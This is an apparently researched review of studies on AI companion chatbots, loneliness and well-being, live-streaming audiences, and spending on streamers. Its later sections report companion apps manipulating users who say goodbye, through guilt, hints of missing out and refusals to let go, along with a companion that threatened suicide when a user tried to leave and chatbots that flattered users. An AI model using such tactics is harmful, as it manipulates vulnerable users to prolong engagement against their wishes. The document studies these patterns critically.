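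The people who confided most in the chatbot probably had low well-being before they started using it, which may partly explain why disclosure went with low well-being. Zhang and colleagues found emotional distress in 60.8% of the high-disclosure conversations and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could become a pretend parent. Disclosure is linked to better well-being in human relationships, but people who confide in friends already have friends to support them, so this contrast doesn't show that talking to the chatbot made anyone feel worse.

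How long people use a companion chatbot may matter less than whether they can control their use. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active users, found no direct association between session length and loneliness. However, users with longer sessions tended to have more problematic use, which was in turn associated with more loneliness.

### Users with few friends

Press coverage of the Character.AI survey focused on isolated people. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* states that users with limited offline networks felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots, and that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor well-being, especially when they mainly wanted companionship.

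The survey can't support the first claim because participants answered it only once. The second claim conflicts with the coefficients Zhang and colleagues report. They asked how many relatives and friends participants could talk to about private matters, and tested whether that number changed the association between chatbot use and well-being. The table shows the differences in well-being their model predicts for people one standard deviation above or below average in network size and intensity. Each figure is the difference, in points, from a person average in both.

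| | Light use | Intensive use |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| Large network | +0.37 | +0.65 |

People with small social networks had lower well-being however they used chatbots. But intensive use was associated with well-being 0.72 points higher among people with small networks and only 0.28 points higher among people with large ones, which is the opposite of what the article suggests. The researchers interpret these numbers as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends. The numbers are equally consistent with isolated people gaining the most from heavy use, and a one-off survey can't show which interpretation is right.

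Companionship use was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree whether people had many friends or few. The association differed by 0.07 points for each standard deviation of network size, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.51), and a further test ruled out a difference large enough for the researchers to consider meaningful. There was no sign that companionship use harmed isolated people more than others, or that it made up for their lack of friends. People with smaller networks were slightly more likely to choose companionship as their main purpose, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation.

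Results from older people in Guangzhou, China, were more favourable. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, and the difference was larger among people with few human connections. But among the companionship users, those more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. This was also a one-off survey, but it suggests that findings from young American users of character chatbots may not apply to everyone.

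### A year later on Character.AI

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, including 108 who had stopped using the chatbots. The researchers tracked how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how readily they confided in them.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them a year later. They also used them more for companionship (a standardised coefficient of 0.32) and confided more readily (0.28) than people who had started with lighter use, even after accounting for how much they had confided and sought companionship in the first survey. People who had confided more readily at the start did not use chatbots more intensively later (−0.03) and were not clearly more likely to use them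 for companionship (0.08). These results suggest that heavy use leads to confiding more than the other way round.

Among the 331 people still using the chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship also rose, from 173 to 217. Some had presumably started using them for entertainment and later came to value the company. A designer who asks only new users what they want from an app would miss this change.

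The researchers gave people who had quit a score of zero for all three aspects of use, so anything that made people less likely to quit would also seem to increase their confiding. The researchers repeated their analyses with only the 331 continuing users and report consistent results. They did not measure loss of control, so growing use in this study may be emotional reliance, ordinary enjoyment or problematic use.

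### How small the displacement path is

Zhang and colleagues also tested for displacement of time with people. In the second survey, participants estimated how long they spent with others in person each day, from less than ten minutes to more than three hours. The analysis then had two steps. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association between chatbot use and well-being that runs through time with people:

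−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This effect is tiny. Judging from the spread of answers to the six questions, one standard deviation of well-being was about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale, so a one-standard-deviation increase in intensity would lower well-being by about 0.03 points through reduced contact. Between extremely heavy and extremely light users, four standard deviations apart, the difference would be about 0.13 points. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but that only means the effect is unlikely to be exactly zero.

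Taken at face value, the coefficients in Zhang and colleagues' study suggest that reduced contact explains less than a third of the association between sustained use and lower well-being. The researchers conclude that it is the main explanation, but after they accounted for contact, intensity still had an association of −0.06 with well-being, more than twice the part that ran through contact. This remaining association narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), which isn't evidence that it is zero.

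A more serious problem is that the researchers measured chatbot use, contact and well-being for this analysis in the same survey and had not asked about contact a year earlier, so they can't tell whether anyone's time with people had fallen. Their question about contact counted colleagues and classmates as well as friends. Losing a job could therefore explain the whole pattern, by leaving someone seeing fewer people, feeling worse and having more time for chatbots. The analysis accounted for age, gender, relationship status, length of chatbot use and earlier well-being, but not for employment. Intensity in the first survey had no direct association with well-being a year later.

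Almost 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they were no longer active on the recruitment site. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use. The researchers corrected for this statistically using estimates of how likely each person was to return, but the correction can't account for differences they did not measure. If the heaviest users have the most serious problems, the study may have missed many of them.

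A small average loss of contact can also hide large losses for a few people, and even a study that found no average loss could include some people who had stopped seeing their friends. Ines loses no human contact if she writes to the app instead of scrolling through her phone in bed, but she and her sister both lose some if she writes to it instead of having lunch with her sister. The question about contact also covered only time in person, so a phone call to her sister would not have counted.

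### A year of surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. Hedrih reports that 979 people completed all four surveys, and that between 26% and 30% said in each survey that they had recently used chatbots for social purposes. These included advice on life decisions as well as regular conversation and companionship, so the study covers much lighter use than the research on Character.AI does.

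Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use increased also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey, so isolation and social chatbot use could each increase the other. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still used chatbots more later on, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

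Elizabeth Dunn attributes the difference to how stable the two measures are. According to the Association for Psychological Science, she thinks a few months of chatbot use may change how isolated someone feels but is unlikely to change their whole self-image. That is plausible, but the study measured isolation with a single question, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that disconnected people turn to chatbots is stronger because that finding appeared with both measures.

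The researchers also found no increase in chatbot use after breakups, moves and other major events. This removes one rival explanation, that a crisis was driving both the loneliness and the use. Smaller or slower changes, such as a friendship that fades over several months, could still have affected both.

A shorter study, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by AI in the second survey were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more social anxiety later, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, but the model didn't yield usable results. The findings may therefore partly reflect what kind of student finds AI supportive.

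### The four-week randomised trial

Random assignment could settle whether chatbot use causes such changes, provided that researchers randomise the use itself. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) instead randomised the format and topic of conversations. For four weeks, participants talked to a chatbot by text or voice about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. On average, they were less lonely at the end than at the start, especially after talking to an engaging voice. Participants who chose to talk for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes, including less contact with other people.

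The trial by Fang and colleagues compared voice with text and personal topics with impersonal ones, but everyone in it used a chatbot, so it can't show how much loneliness would have fallen without one. Loneliness might have fallen anyway, as it did among people who only answered daily questions in the study of Jessie by De Freitas and colleagues.

*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, 2025) disputes the finding about longer use. Participants chose how long to talk, and lonelier people may have chosen to talk more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. Ophir and colleagues doubt that so little conversation could have made people much lonelier. They add that a trial with such light use also can't show that heavy use is safe.

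One of their statistical arguments is mistaken. Fang and colleagues predicted loneliness at the end from daily use, while controlling for loneliness at the start. Ophir and colleagues say that this can't separate the effects of use from earlier loneliness, and recommend predicting the change in loneliness instead. But if Y₁ is loneliness at the start, Y₂ loneliness at the end and X daily use, the original model is

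Y₂ = a + bY₁ + cX

and subtracting Y₁ from both sides gives

Y₂ − Y₁ = a + (b − 1)Y₁ + cX

The coefficient for daily use, c, is the same in both analyses. A very lonely person who talked a lot and improved more than expected would count in the chatbot's favour in either. The objection that people chose their own amount of use still stands, because controlling for loneliness at the start can't account for what happened afterwards. For example, someone who fell out with a friend in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more and also finished the month lonelier.

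### Whether low well-being comes first

The evidence that lonely or unhappy people turn to AI for company is stronger than the evidence that doing so makes them lonelier or unhappier. Folk and Dunn found the first effect with two measures and the second with only one. In the year-long study of Character.AI users, lower well-being was associated mainly with use at the time of the second survey. This could be because people who had recently become unhappy were using chatbots more, or because recent use affected well-being more than use a year earlier.

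Some evidence points to harm. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) combined 18 interviews with a quasi-experiment on social media posts, which tried to isolate the effect of companion use without random assignment. Companion use was associated with more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also with more expression of grief and more attention to other people. The increase in distressed language may reflect people writing more openly about their troubles once they have begun to talk about them, rather than feeling worse. The interviewees described emotional validation and practice for social situations, but also risks of over-reliance and withdrawal.

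Research on human performers provides little evidence about the order of events, because most of the influencer studies surveyed people only once and the longitudinal study Dolan describes coincided with the pandemic. The closest comparison is Fam and Männikkö's analysis of problematic media use in general. It found small effects in both directions, similar to the loop Folk and Dunn found with their measure of isolation.

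Researchers could test whether heavy companion use lowers well-being by asking a random half of existing heavy users to halve their time on the app for two months, and recording whom people in both groups saw and how they felt. If both groups felt equally well, low well-being was probably leading people to the app. If those who cut down saw more of their friends and felt better, heavy use would be doing harm by displacing time with friends, and more harm than the surveys suggest. Those who cut down might instead feel worse, because the app had been most of their company.

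## Other viewers as a protection that private chat lacks

Most of the people in these studies talked to their chatbots alone. If one of them kept writing until three in the morning, or became convinced that the chatbot missed them, nobody else was there to notice. A stream has other viewers, who can read each other's messages and reply.

Some viewers may become friends with each other. Suppose Ines mentions her driving test in the chat and a regular called Tom replies that he failed three times. They start greeting each other most evenings and later message each other outside the stream. Ines came for the streamer, but she now also knows someone who could meet her for coffee.

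Other viewers can also tell Ines when she is going too far. If she writes that the streamer sounded sad because of her absence the night before, somebody will probably tease her. If she is still there at two in the morning for the fifth night running, Tom may tell her to go to bed. In a private chat, only the chatbot can contradict her, and the warmer chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested were more likely to agree with users.

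This protection has gaps. Most Twitch viewers never write in the chat, so other viewers don't know they are there. In a large stream, the chat also moves too fast for anyone to keep track of one person. Lonely viewers reacted more favourably to a large audience in the experiment described by the University of Florida, so they may choose the streams where others are least likely to notice them.

### What friends in the chat add

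Wolff and Shen (2024), in *Social Live-Streaming Use and Well-Being*, asked 396 Twitch users how often they wrote in their favourite streamer's chat and how strong their parasocial relationship with that streamer was. They also measured three parts of social capital, the resources people gain from their relationships: close ties with other viewers, a sense of belonging to the channel, and agreement with the streamer's values. They used a ten-item questionnaire to measure well-being, including optimism and a sense of accomplishment.

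People who chatted more had slightly higher well-being. *Participation and Financial Commitment on Social Live Streaming Services* (Wolff, 2021) reports the full figures and breaks this association down into several routes.

| Route from chatting to well-being | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.089 | 0.003 to 0.174 |
| Through ties with other viewers | 0.045 | 0.012 to 0.089 |
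| Through belonging to the channel | 0.013 | −0.009 to 0.038 |
| Through sharing the streamer's values | −0.011 | −0.033 to 0.000 |
| Through the parasocial relationship (separate model) | 0.006 | −0.012 to 0.027 |

People who chatted more had more ties with other viewers (0.528), and people with more ties had higher well-being (0.086). The path through these ties makes up about a third of the total association between chatting and well-being. People who chatted more also had a stronger parasocial relationship with the streamer (0.18), but that relationship had almost no association with well-being. The analysis accounted for offline support, so the link between ties and well-being does not simply reflect sociable people having friends everywhere.

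The effects are small, and participants answered the survey only once. Wolff points out that people in good psychological health may simply chat more. One of the well-being items is about belonging in one's community, and a viewer with friends on Twitch might agree with it because of those friends. The survey took place in February 2021, during the pandemic, when online friends may have mattered more than usual.

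Viewers who shared more of the streamer's values had lower well-being (−0.111) than others with similar ties and a similar sense of belonging. This could be a statistical artifact, because the three parts of social capital overlap and the model includes them all. If it is real, viewers benefit from each other's company but not from adopting the streamer's values.

Simply being in an audience seems to bring viewers little benefit. In Wolff's analysis, people who read the chat more often felt a stronger sense of belonging (0.108) but did not have more ties or higher well-being. Berube (2023) summarises a study by Yuan and Lee in *Examining Different Viewer Engagement Patterns for Social Capital on Streaming Communities*, which found that taking part and donating were associated with social capital but hours of watching were not. A companion app that only displayed how many other people were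 online would therefore probably not help its users, who would need to talk to each other.

Neither study measured loss of control, so neither shows that viewers restrain one another. The viewers most likely to do so are moderators, who are often long-standing viewers themselves. They greet newcomers, answer questions and deal with abuse. Wolff found that streams with more moderator activity had more chatting per viewer, but also more spending per viewer. The data don't show whether moderators notice when someone is watching too much.

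### An AI performer with a human audience

Neuro-sama, a VTuber with no human performer, is the closest thing to a natural comparison between an AI with an audience and an AI without one. A language model generates its words, and an animated girl speaks them live on Twitch, often alongside its developer, Vedal. *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (Hu and Freeman, 2026) reports that by November 2025 it ranked eighth on Twitch's all-time list of channels by peak subscriptions.

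Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, surveyed 334 fans, interviewed 12, and analysed chat from eight of Neuro-sama's streams and from two human VTubers with similar shows. Almost all the fans were fond of Neuro-sama (99%) and found its streams comforting (98%). These figures are weak evidence about viewers in general, because the researchers recruited largely through fan groups and offered Neuro-sama plush toys as prizes.

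The fans were attached partly to their community. When asked for the community's most important in-joke, 34% named "The Swarm", which began with Neuro-sama's fictional plan to conquer the world with drones and became the fans' name for themselves. Fans also watched special events together, and 19% said these events had turned them from casual viewers into regulars.

An audience also makes an AI's attention scarce again. The logs contain 550,628 chat messages in 20.6 hours, or about 445 a minute, and no performer could answer them all aloud. Fans paid to have a message highlighted about 41 times an hour, compared with about 12 for each of the human VTubers. In 85% of the paid messages to Neuro-sama, viewers tried to steer the show by asking a question or giving an instruction, whereas more than half of those to the human VTubers responded to something the streamer had already said or done.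 One viewer paid to ask what Neuro-sama remembered about them, and Neuro-sama began asking for viewers' birthdays.

Ye and colleagues conclude that Neuro-sama's fans are paying to take part in the performance. But when they asked paying fans why they paid, 81% cited affection for Neuro-sama and 77% cited support for Vedal. Both could be true, since fans may pay out of affection and use the paid message to make something happen on the stream. A user of an AI companion can steer every conversation without paying for each message, but nobody else sees the result.

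Ye and colleagues also argue that consistency makes Neuro-sama seem authentic. A human VTuber can slip out of character and remind viewers of the performer behind the avatar, but Neuro-sama has no performer. One interviewee praised it for role-play that "never breaks character", and 83% of the fans surveyed saw a coherent and distinctive personality. More than 90% also found Neuro-sama less predictable than human VTubers, so fans apparently value a stable character who says surprising things. But the researchers did not ask fans to rate the authenticity of human VTubers for comparison, so the link between consistency and authenticity remains an interpretation.

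### What the audience notices and what it encourages

Hu and Freeman analysed 1,891 comments on a YouTube channel where fans post clips of Neuro-sama. In the comments, viewers interpreted the AI together and sometimes disagreed. Some took a badly timed blush as a sign of real embarrassment, while another wrote that text completion feels no emotions. According to one commenter, a single conversation on stream set off hours of philosophical discussion in three fan chats. Someone who saw the same blush in a private app could discuss it there only with the app. Hu and Freeman did not track whether these discussions changed anyone's mind, and many of the comments encouraged others to see Neuro-sama as a person growing up.

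In 9.25% of the comments, viewers also raised concerns about emotional damage. Some disliked being left sad when the AI had already moved on to a joke. One was uncomfortable when Evil Neuro, Vedal's second AI character, kept urging a guest streamer to mix chicken with drugs, because the guest had seemed to be struggling in recent months. Such attention could protect people, but this guest was well known, and an anonymous viewer in the same state would have been much harder to spot.

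The percentage is not an estimate of how many viewers are worried, because Hu and Freeman left out comments of ten words or fewer and deliberately took a larger share from less popular videos.

An audience can also make an AI worse. Several commenters blamed viewers for rewarding Neuro-sama's cruelty, and one thought its sense of right and wrong depended on "what would be funny to twitch chat". Another said that Vedal had received death threats from someone upset by the AI. But public misbehaviour has consequences. In early 2023, Twitch temporarily banned Neuro-sama for hateful conduct after it made remarks that included doubts about the Holocaust. If a companion app made such remarks to one user, nobody else would know unless that user reported them.

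Neuro-sama differs from a companion app in too many ways for studies of its fans to isolate the effect of other viewers. It streams for a few hours at a time, rarely answers any one viewer, and often appears with its developer. Neither study measured loneliness or loss of control.

No study has yet randomly assigned people to an AI with an audience or without one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika to a group that used no AI. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, everyone used the chatbot alone. A trial of group and private chatbots would have to account for each person in a group getting fewer replies. It could give some people a private chatbot, some the same chatbot in a group of a dozen, and some a private chatbot that replies only as often as the group chatbot replies to each member. If the group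 members did better than the people with equally few private replies, the other users would probably be the reason.

### Whether a fictional character helps people keep perspective

An animated face might help people keep perspective by reminding them that they are watching a character. The 21 VTuber viewers interviewed for *Entertainers Between Real and Virtual* all knew that the performer and the character were separate. A few preferred the greater distance. One found it comforting to enjoy the videos "without committing anything", and another found it strange to think about what the performers were like as people and preferred not to.

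Many of the others felt less distance over time. They said VTubers usually stay close to the character at first and gradually show more of their own personality. Viewers drawn in by the character's design often stayed for the performer, and the rare moments when a VTuber talked about their own life felt especially personal. A fictional frame may therefore work best for people who already want distance, and gradually lose its effect on those who become attached.

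Fans became attached to Neuro-sama even though there is no hidden person to discover. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 72% described it as a technical project, 70% as a virtual friend and 69% as an "electronic daughter" in need of care. At least 42% must have chosen both of the first two descriptions, so they knew what they were watching and still described it as a friend. Ye and colleagues conclude that telling people they are dealing with an AI is not enough to prevent overattachment, although they did not measure whether anyone's attachment was harmful.

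Keeping perspective on Neuro-sama can take more than knowing it is an AI. Some interviewees compared their affection to liking an anime character, while others said they responded to Neuro-sama as they would to a person. Whether viewers see it as a character or a person may matter more than its cartoon face. Heng and Zhang found that anxious attachment was more strongly associated with problematic use among people who considered AI humanlike. Neuro-sama has argued on stream that its emotions are real, and one fan traced their attachment to those discussions. A companion that claims real feelings would probably lose much of whatever distance a cartoon avatar provides.

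### Communities that reward devotion

Other viewers protect someone only if they think there is a problem, and fan communities often admire behaviour that outsiders would question. At a birthday stream for Evil Neuro, many viewers felt that the character had received less than its sister. Ye and colleagues describe how this shared indignation turned some viewers into the character's protectors, and one fan became a firm member of the Swarm that day. If Ines had watched alone, she might have felt briefly sorry for the character, but being among thousands of indignant fans would have given her more reason to stay.

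*Who Reaps All the Superchats?* (2025), a study of VTubers' income, found that paying members and loyal viewers were more likely to send paid messages. Large agencies try to turn loyal viewers into loyal customers, for example by presenting their VTubers as classmates or families and having them stream together.

Spending money on a streamer may help viewers make friends with each other. In Wolff's survey, viewers who had spent more on their favourite streamer had more ties with other viewers (0.272, with a wide confidence interval of 0.017 to 0.607), and those ties were associated with slightly higher well-being. Spending had no direct association with well-being. Half of the respondents had given their favourite streamer $4.99 or less in total, so the result is weak evidence about people who spend more than they can afford.

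### Forums for companion users

People who use companions alone can still find each other online. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht et al., 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners and found members supporting each other and resisting stigma. Many posts described an AI partner improving the writer's life and few described harm, though some writers admitted to emotional dependency. Top-ranked posts are the ones members liked most, so doubts and bad experiences may be more common than this sample suggests.

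Support of this kind could reduce a user's isolation and still make it harder to question the relationship. In one post, a user announced their engagement to a chatbot called Kasper after five months, with a ring that the user had bought and Kasper had chosen from photos. A colleague might have asked awkward questions, but members of a forum for AI partners have less reason to, and many have often been asked such questions themselves.

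The forum does set one limit, a ban on discussing whether AI is sentient, because the moderators think the subject distracts from members' relationships. The ban may stop members from persuading each other that their partners are conscious, but it also prevents anyone from arguing otherwise. It has affected research too. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) left questions about how humanlike people found their companions out of the survey shared on the forum, after concerns that the questions implied AI consciousness. Participants found changes made by AI companies more disruptive to their relationships than community norms, friends or public opinion, which suggests that the forums put little pressure on members to change how they used AI.

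Forum members also know only what others choose to post. In a stream, Tom can see that Ines is still writing at two in the morning. If she joined a forum for companion users, she might make friends who cared about her just as much, but they would not know about the late nights or the cancelled lunches with her sister unless she told them.

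## Paying for attention and being pressed to stay

Tom gains nothing if Ines stays up until two in the morning, but the streamer and the company behind her companion app may, because both earn more from people who are attached and keep coming back.

### What each business sells

Streamers earn from subscriptions, donations and highlighted messages. *The Spread of Virtual Gifting in Live Streaming* reports that Twitch viewers buy a virtual currency called Bits at about 100 to the dollar and post a message showing how many they are giving. TikTok's gifts cost between one cent and about $560 and set off an animation on the stream. TikTok keeps about half the money, according to Tubefilter's *On TikTok Live, viewers are buying enough virtual gifts*.

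A paid message mainly buys a better chance of being noticed. Ines's free message about her driving test had a one in a hundred chance of a reply. If one viewer a minute pays to have a message highlighted, the streamer has time to answer them all. This only works while most viewers don't pay. Some buyers also want influence, like the Neuro-sama fans who mostly use paid messages to steer the show.

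An AI companion already answers everyone, so its maker has to sell something else, such as a longer memory, romantic or sexual content, or more messages a day. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, note that many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which reward companies for keeping users engaged. Advertising earns more the longer someone stays. A flat subscription gives a company less reason to prolong each conversation, since it pays for the computing behind every reply, but it still needs the user to want to renew.

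### What predicts spending on streamers

Wohn, Freeman and McLaughlin (2018), in *Explaining viewers' emotional, instrumental, and financial support provision for live streamers*, surveyed 230 viewers who had given money to a streamer. Viewers with stronger parasocial relationships gave more emotional, practical and financial support. Lonelier viewers were more likely to give practical help, but the researchers report no such link for money. Everyone surveyed had already donated, so the study can't show what makes a viewer start donating.

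Viewers' bond with a streamer seems to matter more to whether they pay than how much they watch. In *Live Streaming, Playing, and Money Spending Behaviors in eSports* (Wohn and Freeman, 2020), emotional attachment and appreciation of the streamer's talent explained why people supported streamers, but viewing and playing habits did not. *Understanding viewer support in video game streaming*, a survey of 401 people in Latin America, found that loyalty and satisfaction predicted the intention to donate, but enjoyment and trust did not.

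These results describe something like a regular's loyalty to a local café, but viewers who move from cheap gifts to expensive ones may have other reasons. *Influencing factors of users’ shift to buying expensive virtual gifts*, a study of Chinese live streaming, linked this move to anxiety about getting the streamer's attention while others compete for it, and to intimate talk, such as streamers calling viewers their husbands.

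### When support becomes harmful

Most paying viewers probably come to no harm. Surveys cited in *Who Watches Live Streaming in China?* found that 31.5% of Twitch users had spent money on the platform, mostly on subscriptions. In China, 40% of viewers paid, and 5% spent more than 1,000 yuan (about $134) a month. *The Creator Economy Redefined* describes a survey by the pollster Ipsos in which TikTok users' most common reason for giving was to show appreciation for a streamer's content. TikTok commissioned that survey, so it was unlikely to cover regret in much detail.

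The amount alone doesn't show whether spending is a problem. *Young People See Oshikatsu Fandom as Way to Enrich Personal Life* reports that Japanese employees who support a favourite performer, character or team spend an average of 13,305 yen (roughly $90) a month. In another Japanese survey, reported by Unseen Japan, almost half of people in their twenties called such spending a financial burden. But ordinary expenses like rent can also be a burden, so signs of problematic use, such as loss of control, are a better test.

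Some fans spend more on streamers than they can afford. Friday Digital's *Man Who Went Into Debt for Super Chats Reveals His Emotional Struggles* describes a Japanese man who used up savings of 3 million yen in under two years on Super Chats, YouTube's highlighted paid messages. He then borrowed from a consumer finance company to send a large one during an anniversary stream, because he wanted to stand out from other fans. By the end of 2023 he owed more than 2 million yen. Market Realist, citing a Business Insider investigation, describes an American viewer who spent over $25,000 on TikTok battles, in which streamers compete for gifts, and struggled to pay her bills. At her peak she spent up to 50 hours a week on them.

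Tan (谭, 2026), in the China Youth Daily article *“爱播”对我是否真心*, describes a Chinese fan, Ye Siyue, who spent nearly 10,000 yuan on one streamer in two months. She noticed the problem and tried to stop by distracting herself with other streams, but ended up giving about 100,000 yuan to a struggling dancer known as October. Tan also interviewed the researcher Song Xiaofei, who studies live-streaming addiction as a matter of self-presentation. According to Song, gifts, fan badges and rankings let viewers show the community an idealised version of themselves, and this can draw them from light to heavy involvement.

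Public competition plays a part in all three stories. A bond may explain why people give at all, while rankings and countdowns help explain why some give more than they can afford. A few cases chosen by journalists can't establish this. Hiding the rankings from a random half of viewers would be a better test. In its *Notice of Filing of Less-Redacted, Public Complaint* (2025), the Utah Division of Consumer Protection alleges that TikTok admitted internally that its live streams encourage "addiction and impulsive purchasing of virtual items". The state would have to prove this. When the BBC reported in 2019 that some users were pressing others for gifts, TikTok replied that it did not tolerate deceptive behaviour and would strengthen its policies, according to Dazed.

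### A paid copy of an influencer

In May 2023 the American influencer Caryn Marjorie combined the two businesses by launching CarynAI with a company called Forever Voices. The chatbot imitated her voice and manner and charged fans $1 a minute. Fortune reported at the time that it earned about $72,000 in its first week, which at that price is about 1,200 hours of conversation. A week has only 168 hours, so Marjorie could not have sold that much time herself.

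The chatbot had an advantage over an ordinary AI companion because many of its customers already had a bond with Marjorie. It also removed the scarcity that makes a streamer's attention expensive, so its seller had to charge for time instead. Charging by the minute gives the seller a direct reason to prolong every conversation. One week's revenue, some of it from people who were merely curious, doesn't show whether fans would have kept paying.

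Marjorie also gave up some control over what the chatbot told fans in her voice. Reporters soon found that it would hold sexually explicit conversations, and she said nobody had programmed it to do so.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions and found them in 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded half in some of the longest. An app can therefore treat a farewell as a sign that an engaged user is about to leave.

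De Freitas and colleagues audited six apps to see how they respond when a user says goodbye. The users were simulated, although the abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells". GPT-4o wrote messages in the style of a person chatting casually. After four exchanges the researchers sent a standard farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, using new accounts or fresh conversations, and two people independently judged whether each reply was manipulative.

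The rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The widely quoted average of 37.4% covers only these five apps. The sixth, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps can evidently be designed to let users leave without manipulating them.

The audit can't show that the companies intended this behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues say it could come from developers' instructions or the models' training. On three of the apps, they also talked to randomly chosen popular characters, whose writers may have wanted them to be possessive. Advertising doesn't explain the differences either, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed ads.

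The researchers then tested five of the six kinds of reply on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes to a companion, again called Jessie, and said goodbye when told to. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative reply, and the person could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such reply from a fictional app and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

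| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| The user must answer first | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| The user will miss something | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
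| The companion won't let go | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

In 3% of manipulative replies, the companion ignored the farewell. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics.

All five replies kept people chatting for longer, and the most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". It produced the paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement. That ratio is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing, and the actual difference was about three messages and 82 seconds. Part of the difference probably reflects ordinary conversation, since people are more likely to ask a question after an unfinished remark than after "take care".

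Anger, not enjoyment, accounted for the additional messages people sent after each of the five replies. Curiosity also played a part when the reply hinted at something more. In a sample of 250 people who wrote again, three quarters repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite about it. One offered to come back after eight that evening. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

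People who read the fictional company's most effective reply, the one that kept users longest, were no more inclined to quit than those who read a neutral goodbye. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas explains that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. But in his own data, readers rated the reply as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, so they may have noticed the manipulation and not minded. Either way, a company that dropped only the replies users complained about would keep the most effective one.

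These experiments lasted minutes and involved people with no relationship to Jessie, so they can't show whether months of such replies make anyone lose control, or whether regular users learn to ignore them.

### Companions that resist being left

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) provides evidence on longer relationships from interviews with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The participants used a wide range of systems, including general assistants such as ChatGPT.

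Much of the pressure they described was mild and constant. Some companions ended their messages with another question even when the conversation could naturally have ended. Others asked for reassurance. When one participant complained that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Another companion repeatedly asked its user whether she really loved it, and did not accept her answer when she said yes.

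The worst case involved a character that had insulted its user and told her what to wear. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she has been afraid to try another AI relationship since. Another user had modelled the character on a figure from a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than a plan to retain customers. The company was still responsible for a product that could make such a threat.

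One participant said her AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day. She used them up much faster when they argued, and then had to pay for more. A company that charges this way profits from arguments, though her account doesn't establish that anyone designed them to sell messages.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their interviews show that users felt held onto, but users can't see what a company intended. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, and all of them chose which chats to share, so the study can't show how common this behaviour is among companions. In a milder example from the study, one companion told its user that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people, and added that she would always have the companion.

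### Feeling responsible for an AI

Several of these users were comforting the companion rather than seeking comfort from it. De Freitas argues that this involves the caregiving system, a psychological system separate from attachment that leads people to protect someone who seems distressed. A companion that appears hurt by a goodbye can engage both systems. A user who left would then lose a source of comfort and feel that they were abandoning someone in need.

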